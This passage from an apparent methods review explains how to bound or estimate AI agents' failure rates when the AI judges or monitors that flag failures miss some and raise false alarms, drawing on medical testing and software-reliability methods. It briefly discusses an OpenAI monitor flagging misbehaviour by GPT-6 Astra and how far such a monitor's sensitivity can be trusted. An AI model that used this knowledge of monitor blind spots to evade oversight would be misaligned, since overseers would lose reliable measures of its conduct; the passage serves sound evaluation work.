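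When a judge flags very few cases, the lower bound on the misbehaviour rate is usually zero. GPT-6 Astra's flag rate is 0.063%, so its lower bound is above zero only if the analyst can defend a specificity above 99.937%. The upper bound is more useful here. If the judge catches at least half of the misbehaviour, the true rate is at most 0.13%.

Chen and colleagues also derive bounds from assumptions about how reliable particular verdicts are. If at least 80% of the 100 flags in the running example are correct, the failure rate is at least 1.6%. If at least 99% of the unflagged runs contain no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3.0%. The assumption about flags may be easier to defend, since a reviewer can read 100 flagged transcripts but probably not the other 4,900.

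Asking one judge about each case several times can also narrow the range, if the analyst keeps the whole distribution of answers. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 65%, Chen and colleagues gave each case a score equal to the share of five answers that were positive. They assumed that true positives score at least 0.7 on average and true negatives at most 0.3. The average score over all cases, 0.568, gives bounds on prevalence of 38.3% to 81.2%, and the full distribution of scores narrows them to 47.9% to 78.4%. For example, if prevalence were 80%, the positives could average at most 0.69, the average for the top-scoring 80% of cases. This is below the required 0.7, so the analyst can reject a prevalence of 80%, which the average score alone could not exclude.

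### Three judges of toxic text

Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. The true prevalence of toxic responses was 65%. Three AI judges had labelled the same responses, and the researchers used each judge's measured sensitivity and specificity as a and b.

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
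| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6–78.9% |

The prevalence has to satisfy all three pairs of bounds, so the combined range runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. Both come from GPT-4, and the range is 49.7% to 70.7%. The two weaker judges don't narrow the range, and neither does using the frequencies of all eight possible patterns of verdicts.

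These ranges were certain to contain the true rate of 65%, because Chen and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on the same 1,000 responses, so the example shows how wide the bounds are but does not test whether the method works. The bounds are wide because the method treats measured accuracy as a minimum. The true rate could equal the lower bound of 49.7% only if GPT-4 had caught every toxic response, but it missed a fifth of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which treats the same two accuracy figures as exact, gives 65%.

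An analyst who can also defend upper limits on accuracy gets a narrower range. In the running example, a sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.9 and a specificity between 0.99 and 0.995 would give bounds of about 1.1% to 3.0%.

The measured accuracies are also uncertain, so Chen and colleagues replaced all six with lower confidence limits that should hold together at least 95% of the time. This lowered GPT-4's minimum sensitivity to 75.5% and its minimum specificity to 82.3%, and widened the bounds to 46.8%–74.4%.

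Keeping only the number of votes for each response widens the bounds more. They become 34.8% to 73.1%, nearly twice as wide as the original 49.7% to 70.7%, because the analyst can no longer tell a vote by GPT-4 from a vote by Claude-2 and has to use the judges' average accuracy. Two votes can mean quite different things depending on which judges cast them. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo alone flagged 25% of the responses, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 alone flagged only 1%.

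For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available. Chen and colleagues applied the average accuracies from the labelled responses and got prevalence bounds of 55.4% to 100%. The lower bound may be too high, because the judges must have behaved differently on the two sets. The three judges unanimously flagged 44.4% of the larger set, but only 26.2% of the toxic responses in the labelled set. If their behaviour had not changed, they would have unanimously flagged only 26.2% of the larger set even if every response in it were toxic. If they had become more sensitive, the bounds would still hold, but if their specificity had fallen, the true prevalence could be below 55.4%.

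### When the minimum accuracy does not carry over

AI agents present the same difficulty. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled runs by web-browsing agents. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. For an analyst who counts failures, these percentages are the judges' specificity, so a minimum of 0.8 that held for short runs would be far too high for long ones.

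The paper proposes correcting the judge's verdicts only for the kinds of runs that the labelled sample covers, and allowing any failure rate from 0% to 100% for the rest. In a constructed example, a fifth of the runs were of a kind with no usable labels. The method gave bounds of 35.5% to 55.5% on the overall failure rate, which contained the true rate of 47.5%. Correcting all the verdicts with the judge's accuracy on short runs gave a single estimate of 56.9%, above the upper bound.

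Summarising such a range by its midpoint can mislead, because the data do not favour the midpoint over other values in the range. In a simulated leaderboard from the same paper, the agents' true scores lay 2.5 percentage points from the middle of their ranges, some above and some below. Ranking the agents by midpoint never recovered the true order in 1,000 simulations. Ranking one agent above another only when their ranges did not overlap left many ties, but never placed an agent above one with a higher true score.

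### Combining bounds with a few labels

Bounds on the judge's accuracy can also improve a single estimate. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method for developers who have a few expert labels and many AI verdicts. Its experiments typically use 50 cases with both a label and a verdict, and 10,000 with only a verdict.

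A labelled case is a caught failure with probability πS, a missed failure with probability π(1 − S), a false alarm with probability (1 − π)(1 − C), or a correctly cleared case with probability (1 − π)C. For an unlabelled case, the probability of a flag is p, as before. Multiplying these probabilities over all 10,050 cases gives the probability of the whole dataset for any choice of π, S and C. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates are the values that make the dataset most probable. The constrained version allows only values for which S and the false-alarm rate 1 − C fall within ranges the analyst set in advance. The computer starts from the rates in the labelled sample and adjusts them in small steps to make the dataset more probable, moving S or 1 − C back to the edge of its range whenever a step would take it outside.

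The formulas that Shen and colleagues derive show how much outside knowledge of the judge could improve the estimate. For a failure rate of 50% and a judge with S = C = 0.9, the 50 labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Adding the 10,000 verdicts reduces it to 4.3 points, and knowing S and C exactly would reduce it to 0.6. When Shen and colleagues simulated this case with ranges calculated from the 50 labels, the estimates still varied by about 4.3 points. The large gain therefore depends on information about the judge from outside the labelled sample.

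Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot responses. In most of these tests it had a lower mean squared error than every alternative a practitioner could use, including PPI++, which adjusts the estimate from the labelled cases using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled ones. In the main experiments, however, they centred the ranges on the judge's true error rates, which they had calculated from the full datasets and which a practitioner would not know. The ranges could also be narrower than most experts could justify. In one toxic-comment experiment the judge had a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, and a margin of 5% of that rate allows only values from 5.0% to 5.6%.

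Shen and colleagues also tested the method with wrong ranges. In simulations, narrow ranges centred far from the truth made the estimate as bad as PPI++ or worse, but widening the margin from 5% to 15% recovered much of the lost accuracy. In a more realistic test, they borrowed the ranges from another dataset with the same classifier and the same judge. The judge's false-alarm rate was 12.6% on the hate-speech data but 6.3% on the toxic comments, so the borrowed range contained the true value only if the margin was at least 50%. The method did slightly worse than PPI++ with narrow margins and better with wider ones. They conclude that the method is relatively robust, which is fair if the analyst sets wide ranges. But the false-alarm rate differed by a factor of two between two such similar tasks, so a range borrowed from a similar task can still be far off.

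A wrong range causes bias that remains as cases accumulate, even though the random error shrinks. A slightly wrong range can therefore help when labels are scarce but hurt when they are plentiful. Shen and colleagues also show that for rare failures, errors in the false-alarm rate matter far more than errors in sensitivity. At a failure rate of 1.3%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate causes about 76 times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity.

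In the running example, if the sensitivity is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the true failure rate is about 1.3%. An analyst who wrongly believes that the sensitivity is 0.7 gets 1.4%, but one who rules out a false-alarm rate above 0.5% gets at least 1.9%. Fifty labels would do little to correct such errors, since more than half of all samples of that size would contain no failures.

### The Bayesian reply

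A Bayesian can reply that a and b need a source, just as a prior does. Chen and colleagues want them to come from labelled cases or other external evidence, and recommend using lower confidence limits from a separate labelled sample. If no such sample exists, somebody has to choose the minimum sensitivity, and choosing 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises the upper bound from 4% to 5%. An expert who makes that choice is giving an opinion about the judge, much as the McGill panel did about its tests.

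A hard bound can be a stronger claim than a prior. Setting a = 0.5 gives zero probability to every sensitivity below one half, and no later evidence can change that. The prior beta(8, 2) gives those values a 2% probability, which would rise if the judge missed enough labelled failures. Above one half, however, the prior makes the stronger claim, because it treats a sensitivity of 80% as much more likely than one of 55%, while the bound does not distinguish between them.

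With a single judge, no flag rate can contradict a or b, because the bounds always include the flag rate itself as a possible failure rate. With two judges, the flag rates can sometimes contradict the assumptions. If the first judge flags 2% of runs and is assumed to catch at least half the failures, the failure rate is at most 4%. If the second flags 10% and is assumed to have a specificity of at least 0.95, the failure rate is at least 5.3%. At least one of these assumptions must be false, but the flag rates aren't enough to determine which. Even when the two judges' bounds overlap, they may still be wrong.

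In the refugee survey, if we treat the McGill panel's four 95% ranges as hard limits and let the two tests' errors depend on each other in any way, the observed frequencies are compatible with any prevalence from about 42% to 100%. Dendukuri and Joseph's Bayesian analysis with covariance terms, which used the same ranges but also weighted the values within them, gave a narrower interval, 54% to 99%.

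The bounds assume that the truth lies within all four of the panel's ranges, which the panel never claimed, so they are less cautious than they look. An expert who gives a 95% range expects the truth to fall outside it one time in twenty. If the four ranges were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 81%. The analyst could ask the panel for limits that it considers practically certain, though the bounds would then be wider. Shen and colleagues leave ranges that hold only with high probability to future work, and an analyst who stated that probability would be supplying part of a prior.

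## The case for collecting labels or changing the study design

Priors and bounds both start from beliefs about the judge, but the same effort could go into measuring it. Experts who could spend a day discussing a judge's likely sensitivity could instead spend it reading transcripts, and their labels would be evidence about the judge and runs in question. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a random human audit as the default whenever there is a budget for one, with panels of AI judges as a secondary check. Where labels are scarce, changes to the study design can sometimes identify the error rates instead. These methods need their own assumptions, some of which are hard to defend for AI judges.

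### Checking only the flagged runs

The useful labels that take the least work to collect are those for the flagged cases. In the running example, a reviewer would read 100 transcripts instead of 5,000. The share of all runs that are both failures and flagged is πS, so if the reviewer confirms 60 of the 100 flags, πS is 60/5,000, or 1.2%. The reviewer has removed the false alarms by hand, so the judge's specificity no longer matters and only its sensitivity is still unknown.

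If the reviewer confirms all 100 flags, then π = 0.02/S. The failure rate π could still be 2%, 4% or 20%, depending on whether the judge catches all, half or a tenth of the failures.

Medical researchers often have the same problem, because doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have tested positive. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, Walter discusses studies that apply two tests and confirm only the people with at least one positive result. If the tests err independently, researchers can use the overlap between their confirmed positives to estimate how many cases both tests missed. Suppose that one judge catches 80 confirmed failures and a second catches 70, with 56 caught by both. The first judge caught 56 of the second's 70, so its sensitivity is about 80%. The 80 failures it caught therefore imply a total of about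 100, of which both judges missed six. If the judges tend to overlook the same failures, the true total is higher.

Reading some of the unflagged runs is a more reliable way to learn about missed failures. Suppose a reviewer confirms that all 100 flagged runs are failures, then reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the 4,900 unflagged runs, or 49 runs, are failures. This puts the overall failure rate between 2% and 3%, and the reviewer needs to read only 400 transcripts and have no opinion about the judge. If the reviewer read only 50 unflagged transcripts and found no failures, the upper limit on the overall rate would be 7.7%.

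### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

Lee and colleagues use a labelled sample to estimate S and C, put the estimates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, and calculate an interval that allows for errors in all three inputs. The squared standard error of the estimated failure rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − π)²C(1 − C)/m₀] / (S + C − 1)²

where n is the number of judged runs, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled non-failures. The three terms in the first bracket come from uncertainty about the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Judging more runs shrinks only the first term. The denominator magnifies all three when the judge is poor. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels, which makes the intervals more accurate.

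When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. In the running example, with S = 0.8 and C = 0.99, the failure rate is about 1.3%. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled non-failures, the standard error is also about 1.3 percentage points, and 96% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Increasing the number of labelled non-failures to 1,900 reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues propose first labelling a pilot sample of about ten cases of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

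The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. They wanted to estimate how often each of six models won. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the human votes counted as the truth. In each of 100 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the pairs as the labelled sample and hid the human votes on the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

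Narrow intervals can require many labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the estimated share of correct answers there is zero, so about half of the interval would lie below zero and is cut off. If the same judge had passed half of the answers, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

Anyone with labels can also ignore the judge and count the failures among the labelled cases. On Chatbot Arena, counting would have been more precise than the correction with any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the correction did better. The correction can be less precise than simple counting because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate S and C, and ignores how many failures the sample contained.

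Prediction-powered inference, the family of methods to which PPI++ belongs, does use that information. If the judge flags 1.5% of the labelled runs but 2% of the others, the labelled runs probably include too few failures, so the method raises the estimate. PPI++ makes a larger adjustment when flags and failures coincide more closely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases of interest. Its formulas give these results for the running example, with 1,000 of the 5,000 runs labelled at random:

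| Method | Standard error of the failure rate (true value 1.3%) |
|---|---|
| Counting failures among the labelled runs | 0.35 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.52 points |
| PPI++ | 0.29 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the runs of interest, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that situation. A developer using this correction can therefore collect labelled failures wherever they are easiest to find. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, applies the correction using error rates measured on separate annotated datasets. It calculates intervals by resampling both the models' responses and the annotations.

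### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to decide whether a system's failure rate is below a limit, without estimating the rate itself. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a labelled sample to test this. They calculate the flag rate expected from a system exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge. A system passes if its flag rate is below the result. The margin is meant to keep the chance of passing a system at or above the limit to about 5%.

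Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and the judge caught 20 of 25 labelled failures and wrongly flagged one of 100 labelled non-failures. An agent with a 5% failure rate would have about 5.0% of its runs flagged. The margin lowers the cutoff to 3.2%, so an agent with a flag rate of 2% passes. If the limit is 3%, the cutoff is 1.7% and the same agent does not pass. If the developer knew that S was exactly 0.8 and C was 0.99, the cutoff for the 3% limit would be about 2.9% and the agent would pass.

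Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". In their experiments, every practical method did worse than a test given the judge's true error rates. They suggest narrowing the gap by setting prior limits on those rates, as Shen and colleagues later did. They also warn that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare or the labelled sample is tiny. In the example above, the estimate of specificity depends on a single false alarm.

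### Two groups with different failure rates

Labels may be impossible to get. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to estimate error rates without them by giving two tests to two populations where the disease is not equally common. Lewis and Torgerson call the paper one of the founding works on imperfect tests, and veterinary researchers still use the design.

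The six unknowns are the prevalence in each of the two populations and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests. Each population supplies three free frequencies, so there are also six of those. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions that the prevalences differ, that each test is equally accurate in both populations, and that the tests' errors are conditionally independent.

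An invented example shows how the method works. Two judges read an agent's runs on 2,000 easy and 2,000 hard tasks:

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy tasks** | 105 | 235 | 105 | 1,555 |
| **Hard tasks** | 390 | 370 | 150 | 1,090 |

The first judge's flag rate rises from 17% on the easy tasks to 38% on the hard ones, the second's from 10.5% to 27%, and the share that both flag from 5.25% to 19.5%. If each judge is as accurate on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, these rates differ between the groups only because the hard group contains more failures. As the share of failures increased from 0% to 100%, the three rates would rise in the same proportions to one another as they do between these two groups.

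Conditional independence locates these two end points. In a mixed group, the judges flag the same runs more often than chance predicts, because both react to the failures. In a group of only failures or only non-failures, this extra agreement disappears. If we start from the easy group and apply the observed change three times over, the first judge flags 80%, the second flags 60% and both flag 48%, which is exactly 80% of 60%. If we apply a third of the change in reverse, the rates are 10%, 5% and 0.5%, which again match chance. No other point does. The sensitivities are therefore 80% and 60%, and the specificities 90% and 95%. The easy group lies a tenth of the way from the point with no failures to the point with only failures, and the hard group four tenths of the way, so their failure rates are 10% and 40%. (This also assumes that the judges flag failures more often than non-failures.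 Otherwise the two end points could be swapped.)

This method needs no expert guesses, but it assumes that each judge is equally accurate on both groups of tasks, which is doubtful for AI judges. Hard tasks tend to produce longer and messier transcripts, which are harder to judge. Suppose the first judge's specificity is 90% on easy tasks but only 80% on hard ones. The method then gives failure rates of 12.5% and 50% instead of 10% and 40%, and puts the second judge's sensitivity at 49% instead of 60%. These wrong values fit the data perfectly, because the method estimates six unknowns from six frequencies and has no information left over to reveal the mistake. Choosing two groups of similar tasks would make equal accuracy more plausible, but their failure rates would probably be similar too, which would make the estimates very imprecise.

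Tests on machine-learning classifiers have had mixed results. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the method to datasets whose true labels were known. In one, two classifiers predicted which adults earned more than $50,000 a year in two populations, 10,771 women and 21,790 men. The 95% interval for the men contained the true share of high earners, and the interval for the women missed it by only 0.7 percentage points. On a breast cancer dataset, the intervals for both populations missed the true prevalence.

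### Asking one judge several times

Another design is to have one AI judge rate every run three times, which adds little cost. Each run then receives zero, one, two or three flags. The frequencies of these four outcomes sum to one, so three are free to vary, enough to estimate the three unknowns π, S and C. This requires the three ratings to be conditionally independent given the run's true status.

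Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this assumption in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated every answer ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments to compare with human labels. The models mostly repeated their judgments, and a model that wrongly accepted an answer once tended to accept it again, presumably because the same feature of the answer misled it each time.

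If two ratings of the same item have correlation ρ, N ratings of that item carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the set of 150 answers that was about half correct, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of an answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings per answer would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent ratings never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ = 0.8.

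Most answers received either no acceptances or ten. A nearly perfect judge would produce this pattern if its ratings were independent, so assuming independence makes a consistent judge look accurate. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model with this assumption in 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for 1 − S, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, never contained the value calculated from the human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points.

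Majority voting does not solve the problem either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* points out that voting makes a judge more consistent on each run, whether the judge is usually right or usually wrong on that run. If a judge misreads a particular transcript 60% of the time, the majority of many readings will almost always be wrong.

Zhang and Martinez propose a model in which each item has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities follow one beta distribution for correct answers and another for wrong ones, and a single extra parameter describes the correlation. With at least five ratings per item, the model is identified for almost all values of its parameters. On the balanced set of answers, its 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in 90% of settings, and the true share of wrong answers accepted equally often. The intervals for that share were 53 points wide on average.

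Repeated ratings show how the probability of acceptance varies across items but not which items are correct, so the method relies on the assumed shape of the beta distributions to separate correct items from incorrect ones. The method also weakens as ρ approaches one, where every rating of an item repeats the first. In simulations with ρ = 0.75 and ten ratings per item, the model still underestimated the sum of the error rates by 10 percentage points, when the true sum was 25%. With the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had a correlation above 0.7.

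A few labels helped far more than extra ratings. For judges that barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers, labelling five to seven items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 28.6 points to 3.0. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that this result exaggerates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items to match the true proportion of correct answers. In a separate simulation with labels chosen at random, labelling 10% of the items also removed most of the bias.

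### Where priors return

Labels collected on other data measure the judge's accuracy on that data, which may differ from its accuracy on the data being evaluated. The Santa Clara antibody study, which found 50 positives among 3,330 residents, shows how much this can matter. To check the test, the researchers used results from 401 samples known to lack antibodies, of which 399 were negative, and 122 samples known to contain them, of which 103 were positive. They concluded that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases.

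Gelman and Carpenter combined the survey and the checks in a Bayesian model with flat priors and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the prevalence. Two false positives among 401 samples suggest a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But a rate of 1.5% would produce two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time, and it would account for all 50 positives in the survey.

Even this model assumes that the test was equally accurate everywhere. The Santa Clara team later assembled 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity, and the results varied more than a single pair of error rates would predict. In the data published with *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022), the test detected 78 of 85 positive samples in one study, 27 of 37 in another and 25 of 35 in the third. None of these samples came from the survey, so the analyst has to judge how much the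 test's accuracy in Santa Clara might differ from its accuracy elsewhere.

Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the test's accuracy vary between sites and estimated how much it varied. They had only three studies of sensitivity, which are too few to estimate its variation. With a weak prior on that variation, the sensitivity in Santa Clara could be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%, and the interval for prevalence widened to between 0% and 16%. A prevalence of 16% would mean that the test missed about nine infections in ten.

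| Assumption about the test's accuracy | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|
| The same at every site (original checks) | 0–1.8% |
| Varies between sites, weak prior on the variation | 0–16% |
| Varies between sites, stronger prior on the variation | 0.1–2.1% |

Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity implausible and chose a stronger prior. Under a typical value from this prior, a new site would have about a two-thirds chance of a sensitivity between 78% and 87%. The choice is open to question because all three observed sensitivities (92%, 73% and 71%) fell outside that range, although chance could explain part of the difference in such small samples. Gelman and Carpenter argue that any reasonable analysis depends on a judgement like this. Treating accuracy as constant, as the original team did, amounts to a prior that the variation is exactly zero.

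AI judges pose the same problem when a developer measures a judge on one agent and uses it on another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* derives the resulting bias. If the labelled sample gives S₀ and C₀ but the judge's true rates on the new agent are S and C, the correction misses the new agent's failure rate by

[π(S − S₀) + (1 − π)(C₀ − C)] / (S₀ + C₀ − 1)

In the running example, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98% would double the estimate by adding about 1.25 points, and a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40% would halve it by subtracting about 0.6 points. More labels from the old agent would not remove either error. In the paper's simulation of four agents, the correction used the judge's exact average error rates, but the estimates were still wrong by up to 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly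 in 250 attempts.

The same failure can occur with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared labelled sample put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). The judge graded Gemma's answers barely better than chance, with an S + C − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

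Fiedler recommends checking whether S + C − 1 differs between models before sharing labels. This check needs labels for every model, which removes much of the saving, and passing it doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in S + C − 1 was small enough to be due to chance, and the models' true accuracies were almost identical. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

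A random audit of the new agent's own runs avoids the transfer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* recommends a version in which a statistical model predicts each run's chance of failure from the judge's verdict and features such as length. Humans label a random subset, and the estimate is the average prediction plus a correction for the prediction errors found in that subset. If the audit covers 10% of runs, each error counts ten times, to represent the audited run and nine similar runs that nobody checked. The correction therefore cancels the prediction errors on average, even if the judge is useless. In the four-agent simulation, this method kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

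The audit still needs human reviewers who can recognise a failure when they read one, and they have to read many more transcripts when failures are rare. Even if all 34 flags that OpenAI's monitor raised for GPT-6 Astra were correct, reviewers would have to read about 4,800 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour to conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor had caught at least half of all misbehaviour. A developer who cannot review that many still has to rely on someone's opinion of the monitor's sensitivity.

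## The case for partial priors and worst-case answers

Expert opinion is usually vaguer than a beta distribution. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that an agent fails on at most 1 in 10,000 runs, but has no view about how to spread the other 10%. An analyst who needs a full prior might choose beta(1, 23,025), which puts 90% of its probability below that rate. But this distribution also gives a probability of only one in ten billion that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, so before seeing any runs, the analyst is almost certain of something the engineer never said.

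Conservative Bayesian inference avoids adding such opinions by accident. The experts state only the few beliefs they can defend. The analyst then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and reports the worst resulting posterior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, for software whose failure could be dangerous. They argue that claims about safety are rarely certain, so expert judgement will always play some part in them. Such software often passes all its tests, which leaves the answer very sensitive to the shape of the prior.

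Robust Bayesian analysis also works with a set of priors, but it reports both the highest and the lowest posterior to show how much the choice of prior matters. A conservative analyst only asks whether the lowest is good enough, as Salako and Muhammad explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

### One belief and 1,000 clean runs

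Suppose the agent completes 1,000 independent runs and a perfect judge finds no failures. The only prior information is the engineer's 90% belief that the failure rate π is at most 0.0001. The developer wants to claim that π is at most 0.001.

For a given π, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − π)^1000. Let G be the total of prior probability times this number for the failure rates that satisfy the claim, and B the same total for the rates that violate it. The posterior confidence in the claim is

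G / (G + B)

The worst prior makes G as small as possible and B as large as possible. The engineer's 90% has to lie somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. Clean runs become less probable as π rises, so this 90% contributes least to G if all of it is at 0.0001. The other 10% has to lie above 0.0001. Any of it between 0.0001 and 0.001 would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above 0.001. It also puts it only just above, because that is where a bad agent is most likely to get through 1,000 runs without failing. The worst-case confidence is therefore

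0.9 × 0.9999^1000 / (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) = 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) ≈ 95.7%

The clean runs have raised confidence in the claim from 90% to at least 95.7%, whatever the rest of the engineer's prior looks like. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that for a belief of this form, some prior with only two points always gives the lowest confidence. Other priors that agree with the engineer give higher values:

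| Where the 90% lies | Where the 10% lies | Confidence that π ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | just above 0.001 | 95.7% |
| 0 | just above 0.001 | 96.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 98.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 100% |

The fourth row shows how a seemingly pessimistic prior can give an optimistic answer. The prior allows for a much worse agent, one that fails once in 100 runs. Such an agent would almost certainly have failed at least once in 1,000 runs, so the clean record all but rules it out, leaving near certainty that the agent is good.

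The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the agent has completed only 100 clean runs. If the analyst wants the highest possible average failure rate, the worst place for the 10% is near 0.01. That prior would give about 96% confidence in the original claim, but the true worst case is 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism.

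With only the engineer's single belief as a prior, no number of clean runs can support a claim that π is below 0.00005, because that belief is compatible with a rate of exactly 0.0001.

### When the judge misses failures

So far, the judge has noticed every failure. If it has sensitivity S and raises no false alarms, it flags a run with probability πS, so the probability of 1,000 runs without a flag is (1 − πS)^1000. Suppose the experts are willing to say only that S is at least 0.5. The less sensitive the judge, the less its silence proves, so the worst case is S = 0.5:

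0.9 × 0.99995^1000 / (0.9 × 0.99995^1000 + 0.1 × 0.9995^1000) ≈ 93.4%

Halving the sensitivity has almost the same effect as halving the number of runs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 830 clean runs with a perfect judge and 1,660 with a judge that may miss half the failures. If the experts couldn't rule out a judge that misses every failure, confidence would stay at 90% however many clean runs there were. False alarms hardly matter here, since a judge that flagged none of 1,000 runs cannot raise many false alarms.

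This calculation assumes that the judge is equally sensitive whether the agent is good or bad. An agent that fails more often might also fail in ways that are harder to detect. If S can be anything from 0.5 to 1 and can depend on π, the worst case is S = 1 at the low failure rate and S = 0.5 at the high one. Confidence then falls slightly further, to 93.1%.

The method is less helpful if the experts have beliefs about the judge but none about the failure rate. In the running example, the judge flagged 100 of 5,000 runs. Suppose the experts are certain that it raises no false alarms and 90% sure that it catches at least half the failures. These beliefs are compatible with a prior that puts all its probability on a 20% failure rate, so the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 4% is zero. If the experts also said they would remain 90% sure that the judge catches at least half the failures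 whatever share of runs it flagged, the worst-case confidence would be 90%, ignoring sampling error.

### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. It took the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States to be 1.09 per 100 million miles. A conventional analysis by the RAND Corporation found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The worst-case analysis requires only 69 million miles if experts are already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they are only 10% sure.

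The saving depends on having good reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety system that is separate from its machine-learning software and that engineers could verify by conventional methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes up the approach and notes that it could make testing feasible when confidence is already relatively high. It also requires all the test miles to come from the same version of the software.

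Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving is needed when the software changes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If experts are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the experts' 90% belief was about the old version and they have only a weaker belief to connect it to the new one.

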